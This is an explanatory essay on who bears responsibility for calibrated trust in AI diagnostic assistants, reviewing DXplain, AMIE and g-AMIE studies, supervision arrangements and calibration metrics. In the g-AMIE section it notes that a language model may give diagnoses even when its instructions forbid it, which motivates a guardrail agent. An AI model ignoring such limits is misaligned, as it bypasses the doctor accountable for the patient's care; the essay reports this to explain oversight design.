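# Who is responsible for well-placed trust in AI diagnostic assistants: patients, doctors, makers and regulators

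## What diagnostic assistants do and what it means to trust them well

An AI diagnostic assistant is software that takes a description of someone's symptoms and medical history and suggests conditions that could explain them, usually as a list with the most likely first. Doctors call this list a differential diagnosis. Some assistants are for doctors, some for patients and some for both. Those for patients generally add triage advice, which covers how soon to seek care and where. All of these tools make mistakes, so people can use them safely only if they act on the good suggestions and reject the bad ones. There is no agreement about who is responsible for making sure they do.

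### The tools

Diagnostic software is decades older than today's chatbots, and DXplain, a program for doctors, is an early example still in use. According to Massachusetts General Hospital, its Laboratory of Computer Science in Boston began work on DXplain in 1984 and released a first version covering about 500 diseases two years later. A doctor enters findings (symptoms, signs, laboratory results) and gets back a ranked list of diseases. For each pairing of a disease with a finding, DXplain stores two numbers in a very large table, one for how often the finding occurs in that disease and another for how strongly the finding points to it. It also gives each disease rough scores for how common it is and how much it would matter if a doctor failed to consider it. The program combines these numbers using a modified form of Bayesian logic, the standard mathematics for revising a probability as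 evidence comes in. The hospital licenses DXplain only to institutions such as hospitals and medical schools, and warns doctors not to substitute it for their own diagnostic decisions.

A symptom checker is a diagnostic assistant for patients, traditionally in the form of a fixed questionnaire. The user enters their age and sex, picks a main complaint and answers a series of questions, most of them multiple-choice. Each answer determines the next question. The checker then gives a short list of possible conditions, triage advice, or both. Ada and the WebMD Symptom Checker are familiar examples.

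The newest assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever the user writes. They accept ordinary sentences, whereas a doctor using DXplain has to find each symptom in its dictionary of more than 6,100 terms. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) gave 36 difficult, unpublished hospital cases to DXplain and to the early 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the right diagnosis among its top 25 in 26 cases, ChatGPT in 23 and Gemini in 21. This ranking is weak evidence that DXplain is better, because the differences were not statistically significant, the chatbots are several generations old, and Feldman and colleagues work at the laboratory that makes DXplain.

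In one case DXplain ranked a tear in the aorta too low, and the team could trace the error to a single entry in the table, which counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against that diagnosis. Nobody can look up the equivalent entry in a language model. Feldman and colleagues add that a chatbot may give different answers to the same input and can produce entirely false statements.

Some conversational assistants also interview the patient. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, Google's research system Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), with real patients. During the chat, AMIE updates a summary, a working list of diagnoses and a note of missing information, which it uses to generate its next question. Before it presents any possible diagnosis, it repeats its summary to the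 patient for correction. In the study, AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. Its medical behaviour came from instructions and the staged structure of the interview.

### One case, from symptoms to advice

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman has had pain in her left calf for two days, and the calf is warm and swollen. She came home on a long flight four days ago and takes the combined contraceptive pill. A doctor using DXplain would look up each of these facts as a separate term. A symptom checker would start from "leg pain" and might not reach a question about contraception. A chatbot would take the whole story as she tells it, with any omissions.

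A reasonable assistant might return this list:

1. deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg
2. a strained calf muscle
3. a burst Baker's cyst, which is a pocket of fluid behind the knee
4. cellulitis, a skin infection

The triage advice would be to have a doctor examine the leg today, and to call an ambulance if she becomes breathless or has chest pain, because a clot can travel to the lungs.

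Suppose a scan then shows no clot, only a burst cyst. The assistant's top suggestion was wrong, but the correct one was third on its list, and the triage advice was good because nobody could safely have ruled out a clot without looking. If she did have a clot, an assistant could list it first and still advise her to see her doctor next week, which would be a correct diagnosis with dangerous advice. Whether the assistant was right depends on which part of its output one means.

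Researchers score the list by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition is among the first k suggestions. Brodeur and colleagues found the final diagnosis at the top of AMIE's list in 56% of 98 cases, among the first three in 75%, and among the first seven in 90%. A patient who reads only the first suggestion is therefore much less likely to see the correct diagnosis than a doctor who considers all seven.

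Those figures also need some care, because in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis and the benchmark was a clinician's presumptive judgement. The treating doctors had received AMIE's list before the visit, and if it swayed some of them, AMIE would look more accurate than it was. Accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, which may reflect this influence or may mean that those cases were easier to diagnose.

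### Who sees the advice, and when

The woman with the swollen calf might use the assistant alone. She types in her symptoms, reads the list and the advice, and decides whether to go to hospital or go to bed. No clinician sees the exchange unless she shows it to one, and by then she has already followed or ignored the triage advice.

Her doctor might use the tool instead. The doctor then decides what to enter, sees the list, and passes on as much of it as seems useful, and the patient may never learn that software was involved. The doctor can compare the list with an independent diagnosis only by making that diagnosis before opening the list.

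Under live supervision, a clinician watches the conversation between patient and assistant as it happens and can stop it. Brodeur and colleagues used this arrangement in a 2025 study at a Boston primary care practice, where 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A board-certified internist, out of the patient's sight, followed each chat over a video call with a shared screen. The internist had instructions to interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, if the interaction caused serious distress, if anything in the chat could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

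Immediately afterwards, on the same call, the supervisor talked with the patient and corrected any errors. The patient therefore read the suggested diagnoses at the same time as the supervisor, and a correction might come only after the chat. The treating doctor, who was never the supervisor, was supposed to get the transcript and an automatic summary before the appointment. These contained the list of possible diagnoses but not AMIE's plan for tests and treatment. But in 16 of the 60 surveys that treating doctors returned, the doctor reported having had no chance to review the material.

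In asynchronous review, a doctor checks the AI's diagnosis and advice before the patient receives either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment for that individual. A separate component checks every reply for such advice and can remove it before the patient sees it. After the interview, the system writes a structured clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor, who remains accountable for the decision, reviews both beside the full transcript, edits them, and then either approves the message or chooses a follow-up consultation.

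Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, so the results do not show how well the arrangement would work in a busy clinic. The design is also limited because the reviewing doctor works from what the interview brought out. If g-AMIE never asked the woman about contraception, the transcript would contain nothing about the pill, and the doctor would have to notice that the question had not been asked.

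### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from older research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, meaning what the person does with the advice.

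Trusting an assistant and following its advice tend to go together, but workload, effort, lack of time and self-confidence all weaken the link. A woman may fully believe the advice to see a doctor today and still stay at home because she has nobody to mind her children. Another patient may think little of the chatbot and follow it anyway because he has no doctor to call. A survey question about trust would mislead a researcher about what either patient did.

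Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads people to misuse automation. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

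Besides an overall level of trust that matches the system's abilities, Lee and See describe two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates good performance from poor. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Somebody might sensibly trust an assistant on rashes but doubt it on chest pain, or trust its triage advice more than its list of possible diagnoses. Trust also needs to be specific to the moment because software changes. Halfway through the Boston study, the team replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one to fix delays. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but a user's trust in the earlier version would not automatically have fitted the later one. Calibrated trust in diagnosis therefore has to vary with how likely the advice is to be right.

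Model calibration has a confusingly similar name but is a property of the software. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. If an assistant attaches "70%" to a hundred diagnoses and about seventy prove correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Its users may still ignore or misread the percentages. And a doctor with long experience of a tool may know very well when to believe it, even if it never gives a probability.

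Reliance is easier to observe than trust, and experiments increasingly measure it directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "overreliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "underreliance" for rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both, and it depends on being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

An example shows why that ability matters. Suppose a tool makes one suggestion in each of 100 cases and is right in 60. User A follows all 100 suggestions. Users B and C each follow a different set of 60.

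| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed (of 60) | 60 | 48 | 36 |
| Right suggestions rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong suggestions followed (overreliance) | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected (of 40) | 0 | 28 | 16 |
| All suggestions followed | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistakes of reliance | 40 | 24 | 48 |

Trust that matches a tool's average accuracy is not enough. B and C both follow the tool exactly as often as it is right, and both might say that they trust it "about 60%", which would correctly describe its average accuracy. Yet C makes twice as many mistakes as B. C follows 60% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones, as a weighted coin would, and would do better to stop judging and copy A. B follows 80% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, and B's whole advantage comes from telling right suggestions from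 wrong ones.

The table gives every mistake equal weight, but some medical mistakes do more harm than others. Rejecting a correct suggestion of muscle strain may lead to an unnecessary scan, while accepting a wrong one may leave a clot untreated. If B's twelve wrong acceptances were all false reassurances about dangerous conditions, B could be harmed more than C.

Measuring this skill takes more than counting how often a person and a tool agree. The woman's doctor may have suspected a clot before opening the tool, in which case agreeing with it is not reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) draws this distinction. One way to separate agreement from reliance is to record the person's own answer first, then show the advice and see whether the answer changes. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure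 of this general kind. But 20 of the 22 also used novices, so their results may not carry over to doctors.

Overreliance has several causes. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error it can lead to among clinicians. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a doctor never considers a clot because the software's list does not include one.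 Overreliance can also occur without bias. A patient with no medical knowledge may follow wrong advice because nothing available to her contradicts it.

A trusting temperament does not seem to be the main problem either. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This result comes from one experimental condition and is no basis for policy, but it is evidence against the idea that telling everybody to be more suspicious would turn C into B.

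Better information might help people trust diagnostic assistants well. Lee and See say people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information: how it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Performance is hard to judge in diagnosis because the right answer can come late or never. A pilot often finds out within minutes that an instrument was wrong, but in the Boston study, the panel that established the final diagnoses looked back over eight weeks of medical records. A patient whose calf gets better on its own may never find out what was wrong with it.

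### Three meanings of "responsible"

Disputes over who should bring about well-placed trust often mix up several questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate the senses of the word "responsible". Three matter most here. Responsibility as a task concerns who must do something beforehand. Accountability concerns who must afterwards explain what happened and take any blame due. Liability concerns who pays compensation or faces a legal penalty.

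These responsibilities can fall on different people. Suppose the assistant puts muscle strain first and advises rest, a reviewing doctor approves the message, and the clot reaches the woman's lungs. The task of the maker's engineers was to ensure that the interview covered contraception, and the doctor's was to check the transcript. The doctor and the head of the clinic may both have to account to her for what happened. Any compensation may come from an employer or insurer that had no part in the case. The software can have tasks, but according to Porter and colleagues it cannot hold a moral or legal duty, so it cannot be accountable or liable.

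An assigned task can still be unreasonable. Porter and colleagues propose that a task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. A doctor who has two minutes to review each transcript has a task that isn't achievable. *What's my role?* (2024) lists three other failures: nobody assigns the task, two people each hold the same one, or nobody tells the person who holds it. The Boston study had a small example of information not reaching the person responsible for oversight. When a resident, a doctor still in training, saw the patient, the transcript went to the resident and not to the senior physician who oversaw the plan, because the clinic could not predict which senior physician that would be.

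People hold four competing views on how to divide this responsibility. Supporters of medical supervision want a doctor to check the assistant's advice and answer for it, much as doctors already do for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Others put the main responsibility on the maker, who controls what the tool asks, what it suggests and how confident it sounds. A third group looks to regulators and health organisations, since they can decide which tools come into use, on what evidence, and with how much staff time for checking. A fourth group thinks adults should be free to consult an assistant without a doctor's permission and to judge the advice for themselves.

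## The view that a supervising doctor should answer for the advice

The law generally allows only licensed professionals to tell a particular patient what is probably wrong with her and what to do about it. The rules differ between countries, but Vedadi and colleagues describe them as requiring a licensed person to remain responsible and accountable for such decisions at all times. Because a diagnostic assistant has no licence, supporters of medical supervision conclude that it may gather information and draft advice, but that a doctor should decide what the patient is told and answer for it.

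### The argument from accountability

Doctors already supervise other clinicians this way. Nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) and physician assistants interview patients and often diagnose and treat them with considerable freedom, while an overseeing doctor stays accountable for the outcome. In some settings the doctor must co-sign their prescriptions, tests or referrals. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), two of the Google researchers behind AMIE, compare its supervision to that of clinicians in training, who may talk to patients if a doctor supervises closely and the patients consent.

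The precedent is less strict than this implies. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard protocol for such oversight. Some nurse practitioners in the United States need continual direction from a doctor, some need only a written agreement with one, and some practise independently. Those in the Boston clinic that tested AMIE see patients without direct oversight from a senior doctor. A critic might ask why software that is good enough should need a doctor's supervision when some nurse practitioners work without it.

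Supporters of supervision can fairly reply that the independent nurse practitioner has a licence of her own and answers to a professional board, which can take it away. Software cannot hold a duty or answer for a breach of one, as Porter and colleagues argue, so no clinician is accountable for its advice unless one takes responsibility for it. This shows that somebody licensed should answer for the advice, but not that the person must be a doctor or must read every case.

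Another part of the argument is that a doctor in the room can examine the patient. In the Boston study, AMIE could not examine anybody and had no access to patients' medical records. Physical examination is a core part of diagnosis, and what a doctor looks for depends on what the history has suggested. A doctor who suspects a clot in the woman's swollen calf can feel the leg, order a scan and revise the diagnosis. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, adds that family doctors build up knowledge of a patient over years. In Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, she says AI should support that relationship and calls for "clear clinical accountability" before such tools enter the National Health Service. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *AI in primary care*, want AI to act as "secretary, not physician".

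The argument makes two claims. The first is that a patient who comes to harm needs an identifiable person to answer for the advice. The second is that a doctor who checks the advice will make it better. Either can be true without the other. A doctor who signs every message unread is accountable for all of them but doesn't make them safer. In a research study, a doctor who corrects a chatbot's mistakes protects patients, but may not be the person who answers to them. Most people who want supervision want both accountability and safety, but there is less evidence that it improves safety than common sense would suggest.

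Supervision also covers only the advice that a supervisor reviews. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* quotes Douglas Spotts, a board member of the American Academy of Family Physicians, who wants to be the "trusted voice of reason" who helps patients sort through what a chatbot has told them. But the article also cites a March 2026 survey by the health research organisation KFF, in which 42% of people who used AI to learn about their health did not follow up with a professional. A rule that a doctor must answer for the advice can bind a clinic that offers its own assistant, but it protects a person using a general-purpose chatbot at home much less.

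### How g-AMIE puts a doctor in charge

Having a doctor watch every conversation saves no time. Alan Health, a telehealth company, has a similar arrangement for its chatbot Mo, in which a general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues argue that such schemes can never serve more patients than the available doctors can watch. With Google's g-AMIE, which they described in July 2025, they try to keep the doctor's authority while letting the doctor do the work later, at a more convenient time.

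The design depends on the distinction between taking a history, which g-AMIE may do, and giving individual medical advice, which it must leave to the doctor. Vedadi and colleagues define advice broadly, including even suggested lifestyle changes.

Suppose the woman with the swollen calf uses g-AMIE, which interviews her in three phases. In the first, it asks about her main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family. It moves on when it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns. In the second, without showing her the list, it chooses questions that would separate the candidates. It might ask whether she hurt the leg and whether she has travelled recently. In the third, it checks its summary with her, as AMIE does, takes any questions, and tells her that a doctor will receive the transcript.

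The patient may well ask whether she has a clot. Patients often want a diagnosis, and a language model trained to be helpful may give one even when its instructions forbid it. g-AMIE therefore has a guardrail agent that screens its replies and rewrites any that contain individual advice, making at most three attempts per turn so that the conversation does not stall. When one actor in the trial asked about cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and said it could not discuss specific possibilities.

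The guardrail agent has to separate information from advice, though, and even trained people sometimes disagree about which is which. Vedadi and colleagues had three raters label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations, and agreement between them was only 80%.

After the interview, another program writes a note in a format that doctors have used for decades. It has four parts:

- *subjective*, which is what the patient reports
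- *objective*, which is measurements and findings
- *assessment*, which is the list of likely diagnoses
- *plan*, which is what to do next

The program writes the parts in that order so that its diagnoses build on the summary of the facts, and then drafts a message to the patient.

The supervising doctor sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on one screen, which Google designed with the help of ten outpatient doctors. She can edit any part of the note or the draft message but not the transcript. If she chooses a follow-up instead of approving the draft, the patient gets a standard message asking them to come in.

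### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement against two groups of clinicians who, like g-AMIE, had to withhold any advice and then write notes and draft messages. One group was 20 primary care doctors recruited for having at most five years of independent experience. The other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. The actors went through each of the 60 scenarios three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE and once with a member of each group.

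Half of the scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage, and the other half did not. Twenty more experienced doctors reviewed the results on the Google screen. They did not know who or what had conducted each interview, and they were told to act as though they would be responsible for the patient. Nineteen other doctors then rated the interviews, the notes and the reviewers' decisions.

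| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE held back advice about as reliably as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. The raters found no interview in which it had *definitely* given individual advice, and the doubtful cases were mild. In one, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. One doctor in the control group, by contrast, told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that he or she would order blood tests, before any reviewer had seen the plan. But only one rater judged each interview, which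 matters when raters disagree as often as they do on this question.

The accuracy figures come from an AI program that compared each list of diagnoses with the scenario's known answer. Doctors' ratings showed a similar pattern. By the program's count, the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on g-AMIE's list in 91.7% of scenarios.

Each scenario also listed ten "red flag" symptoms that its writers thought worth asking about. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all ten. But about a third of the red flags never came up in g-AMIE's interviews, and the reviewing doctor could ask the patient about them only by opting for a follow-up.

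Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation. This saving makes asynchronous review attractive, but the comparison has limits. The full consultations were text chats from an earlier AMIE study, so doctors were not randomised between reviewing and consulting. Doctors are also not used to working by text chat, and an ordinary spoken visit might be a more useful comparison. When a reviewer asked for a follow-up, the consultation still had to take place.

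The table does not establish that g-AMIE is better than nurses and doctors, because the trial probably underestimates what clinicians can do, as Vedadi and colleagues say themselves. Medical students often learn to link their questions to possible diagnoses, and practising doctors are used to telling patients what they think. In the trial they had to suppress that habit while communicating in writing, and they had no training for the task. Actors played the patients, and the 60 scenarios were not a sample of the cases that come to a clinic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work and employs nearly all of its authors. The last row of the table contains most of the trial's evidence about supervision.

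### What the doctors' edits did

Across all three groups, the reviewing doctors thought they had a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they read, most often the plan. They added tests, sent patients to more urgent care and shortened g-AMIE's long notes.

Independent raters then judged the diagnoses before and after editing. The doctor's edits improved diagnostic quality in four of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios, lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43.

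This result is awkward for the view that a doctor's check will make the advice safer. Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations, including regression to the mean. A fresh opinion is more likely to improve a poor draft than to worsen it, but the reverse is true of a very good draft. g-AMIE's drafts were the best, so they had the least to gain. This fits the table, where reviewers helped most with the weakest drafts.

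The ratings may also have been a poor measure of the edits. Some reviewers edited for billing or for the next clinician who would read the note, while the raters may have had a different purpose in mind. This worry has some precedent, since agreement between people rating doctors' notes fell sharply when emergency departments began using scribes to write them.

The conditions of the review may also have held the doctors back. They had no training in supervising this way and could not ask the patient a quick question. Vedadi and colleagues interviewed seven of the doctors afterwards and heard complaints about how few options they had. Reading and correcting g-AMIE's long notes also took considerable effort.

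These explanations are all plausible, and together they are a good reason not to conclude that doctors make AI advice worse, but they are not evidence that doctors make it better. The high quality of the drafts can't be the full explanation either. The raters judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. In 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the patient's message properly, so in their view a good deal was still wrong with messages a doctor had reviewed.

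The edits did have some value outside the diagnosis. Reviewers improved g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up, although they tended to make its choice of tests worse. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers could also consistently correct false statements in its notes. About one in eight of g-AMIE's notes contained something that did not match the interview, a rate similar to that of the clinicians, who misremembered things. In one case g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and used its supposed absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. A doctor with the transcript beside the note is well placed to catch such errors, because the transcript shows what the patient said.

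Asynchronous review may therefore be easier to justify for checking facts and arranging follow-up than for second-guessing the diagnosis. The trial is limited evidence even for that, since nobody planted known errors in the drafts and counted how many the doctors found, as experiments on automation bias do. For now, the doctor who signs the message is accountable for all of it, including the diagnosis, where her review had the least measurable benefit. This is reasonable if her employer gives her the time and means to disagree with the software, but otherwise her signature mostly determines who is blamed for mistakes.

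### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

The AMIE study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested supervision with real patients and with a doctor present from the start. Between April and November 2025, 114 people signed up and began a chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. 100 finished the chat, and 98 then attended the appointment. Brodeur and colleagues analysed those 98. *The Lancet* published a version of their preprint in October 2026.

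Seven doctors took turns as supervisor, and they never stopped a chat on any of the four grounds. This is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out an uncommon danger. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about three in 100.

A chat could also go wrong without meeting the criteria. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues reported three occasions when a supervisor spoke to the patient about the content. One supervisor asked more about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and there was none. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

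Press accounts of the *Lancet* version give a higher count. Supervisors noted one hallucination, meaning a statement the software had made up, and added clinical information in five conversations, according to Hits Radio and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. If the hallucination occurred in a separate conversation, supervisors corrected or added to six chats, the figure in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). That would be about 6% of the conversations. Two of the three remarks in the preprint were about emergencies, where an omission could matter a great deal if no doctor were listening. The supervisors' corrections are therefore better evidence for supervision than the fact that no supervisor stopped a conversation, which on its own could equally suggest that the supervisor was unnecessary.

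AMIE's full list contained the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, while its first suggestion matched it in 56%, which is a reason to show people the whole list. But a long list can also do harm. One treating doctor rated a chat "somewhat harmful" because the patient became anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Under g-AMIE's rules, a doctor could have removed or explained the suggestion before the patient saw it.

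Brodeur and colleagues also asked doctors to compare AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians, without knowing which were which. The doctors' ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and, if they had time, look at AMIE's own list. This makes the study an unfair test of a program against a person, but the clinicians worked under conditions similar to those that supporters of supervision have in mind, and practical judgement is among the things those supporters expect a doctor to add.

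In 16 of the 60 returned surveys, the doctors had not been able to review AMIE's material beforehand, so they had no chance to add anything. Research staff had to email the material because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, and Brodeur and colleagues expect better software to fix this. In the other 44 cases, clinicians found the material helpful for preparation in 33 and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 25. The surveys do not show whether those changes were for the better. Some supervisors worried about anchoring, in which a doctor settles too early on the first diagnosis she reads.

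The missed transcripts are a serious problem for the argument from accountability. The clinicians who saw patients at the appointment were responsible for their care, but some had not seen the list of possible diagnoses that their patients had already read. The supervisor had seen the list but was not treating the patient. So even with more than one doctor involved in her care, a patient might not have had one who knew her full case.

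Patients liked the experience. Their scores on a questionnaire about attitudes to AI in general rose after the chat and were still higher after the appointment. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam describe this as increased trust in AI. That overstates the result, because the questions were about the usefulness and dangers of AI as a whole, and a patient whose list was wrong could have come away as impressed as one whose list was right. When asked about AMIE itself, fewer than half of the patients said it seemed honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential. They also answered the second questionnaire after the supervisor had talked to them and corrected any errors, so some of their goodwill may have been due to the doctor.

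The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients fared better than they would have with an ordinary appointment. It took place in one academic clinic. Participants had to be existing patients whose records listed English as their primary language, and they needed a computer because the screen-sharing did not work on a phone. Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. No patient went from the chat to emergency care, so the study did not test how AMIE handles real emergencies. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more cooperative.

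The model changed after 50 encounters, so the results also combine two versions of the software. Alphabet paid for this study too, and many of its authors work for Google. Both doctors who scored the accuracy of AMIE's diagnoses were authors, and one, Adam Rodman, had been a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period.

The researchers concluded in *The Lancet* that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Tzortziou Brown also said that the study could not show how safe AMIE would be without such close supervision. Nor can the study show how much supervision is enough. A doctor watched every chat from beginning to end, and every patient then had an appointment with a clinician, so each patient took up more professional time than they would have without AMIE. g-AMIE's later, shorter review would take far less time, but neither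 study compared how many mistakes the two kinds of supervision catch.

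## The view that the tool's maker should prevent misplaced trust

Some people put the main responsibility on the maker of a diagnostic assistant because it can correct a fault for every user with a single update, while a supervising doctor corrects one conversation at a time. The maker also controls the tool's questions and wording, and can count its mistakes by running it on thousands of cases with known answers, whereas a patient sees only her own case.

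A warning that the tool can make mistakes is a poor substitute, because it leaves the user to find them. The woman with the swollen calf would need medical knowledge to do that, and she consulted the tool because she lacks it. The same warning appears beside right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show her which suggestions to reject. If it only makes her follow fewer suggestions, she ends up like User C, who follows right and wrong ones equally often.

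A maker can measure errors on test cases, but the maker of a consumer chatbot usually doesn't see the medical records that contain real patients' final diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues could score AMIE because they had access to the clinic's records. So the maker is in the best position to measure errors, but it needs help from hospitals to do it properly.

### Scoring a tool's confidence

Suppose an assistant attaches a percentage to its first suggestion, and the maker checks 20 invented cases in which the true diagnosis is known.

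| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong | Share right | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.70 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 4 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.36 = 2.80 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a tool's confidence and its accuracy. The maker groups cases by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of cases. If two groups each have half the cases and their gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, the ECE is 0.15.

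To calculate the Brier score, the maker takes the stated probability for each case, subtracts 1 if the suggestion was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result, then averages the squares over all the cases. The two sums in the table add up to 4.50, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. Lower is better on both measures.

ECE and the Brier score can rank tools differently. A second tool that made the same 20 suggestions but labelled each one "60%" would have a perfect ECE of 0, because 12 of the 20 are right. Its Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the first tool's. The first tool was overconfident, but it gave higher percentages to the suggestions that were more likely to be right, and users need that information to decide which to accept. A maker that published only its ECE could therefore look excellent even if its tool's percentages didn't help users make that decision.

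Commercial language models do fairly well on ECE, at least on exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions and asked each to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 91.1% correct, and had an ECE of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 got 90.4% correct but was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third in accuracy and had the lowest ECE, 0.060.

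Calibration also varied by subject, which these averages don't show. Across the six models, the mean ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since each specialty had only 100 questions, and Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty. Still, they have a good case for asking makers to report calibration by specialty, because a patient with a rash and a patient with chest pain may need to interpret the same "90%" confidence differently.

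### Correcting the numbers

If a tool is overconfident in a regular way, its maker can correct the percentages without rebuilding the tool. This is recalibration. The maker runs the tool on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in building it, and fits a rule that converts stated probabilities into more accurate ones. A common rule, known as logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, works on the odds. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) applies it to predictions of death in intensive care. In simplified notation it is:

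log(corrected odds) = a + b × log(stated odds)

The number *a* moves all the predictions up or down, and a *b* below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. For the invented table, the best fit is *b* = 1 and *a* = −0.81, which divides the odds by 2.25. A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80%. A stated 60% becomes 40%. The rule also covers predictions that aren't in the table, so a stated 75% would become 57%. The Brier score improves from 0.225 to 0.20. The ECE falls to 0, but this is weak evidence that the rule works until the maker tests it on new cases.

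Recalibration of this kind changes the percentages but keeps their order, so it can't make an uninformative percentage useful. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives examples of success and failure on non-medical questions. Platt scaling cut one small model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.687 to 0.030. Another model answered 89.2% of questions correctly, but its stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, scoring 0.509 on the usual scale, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

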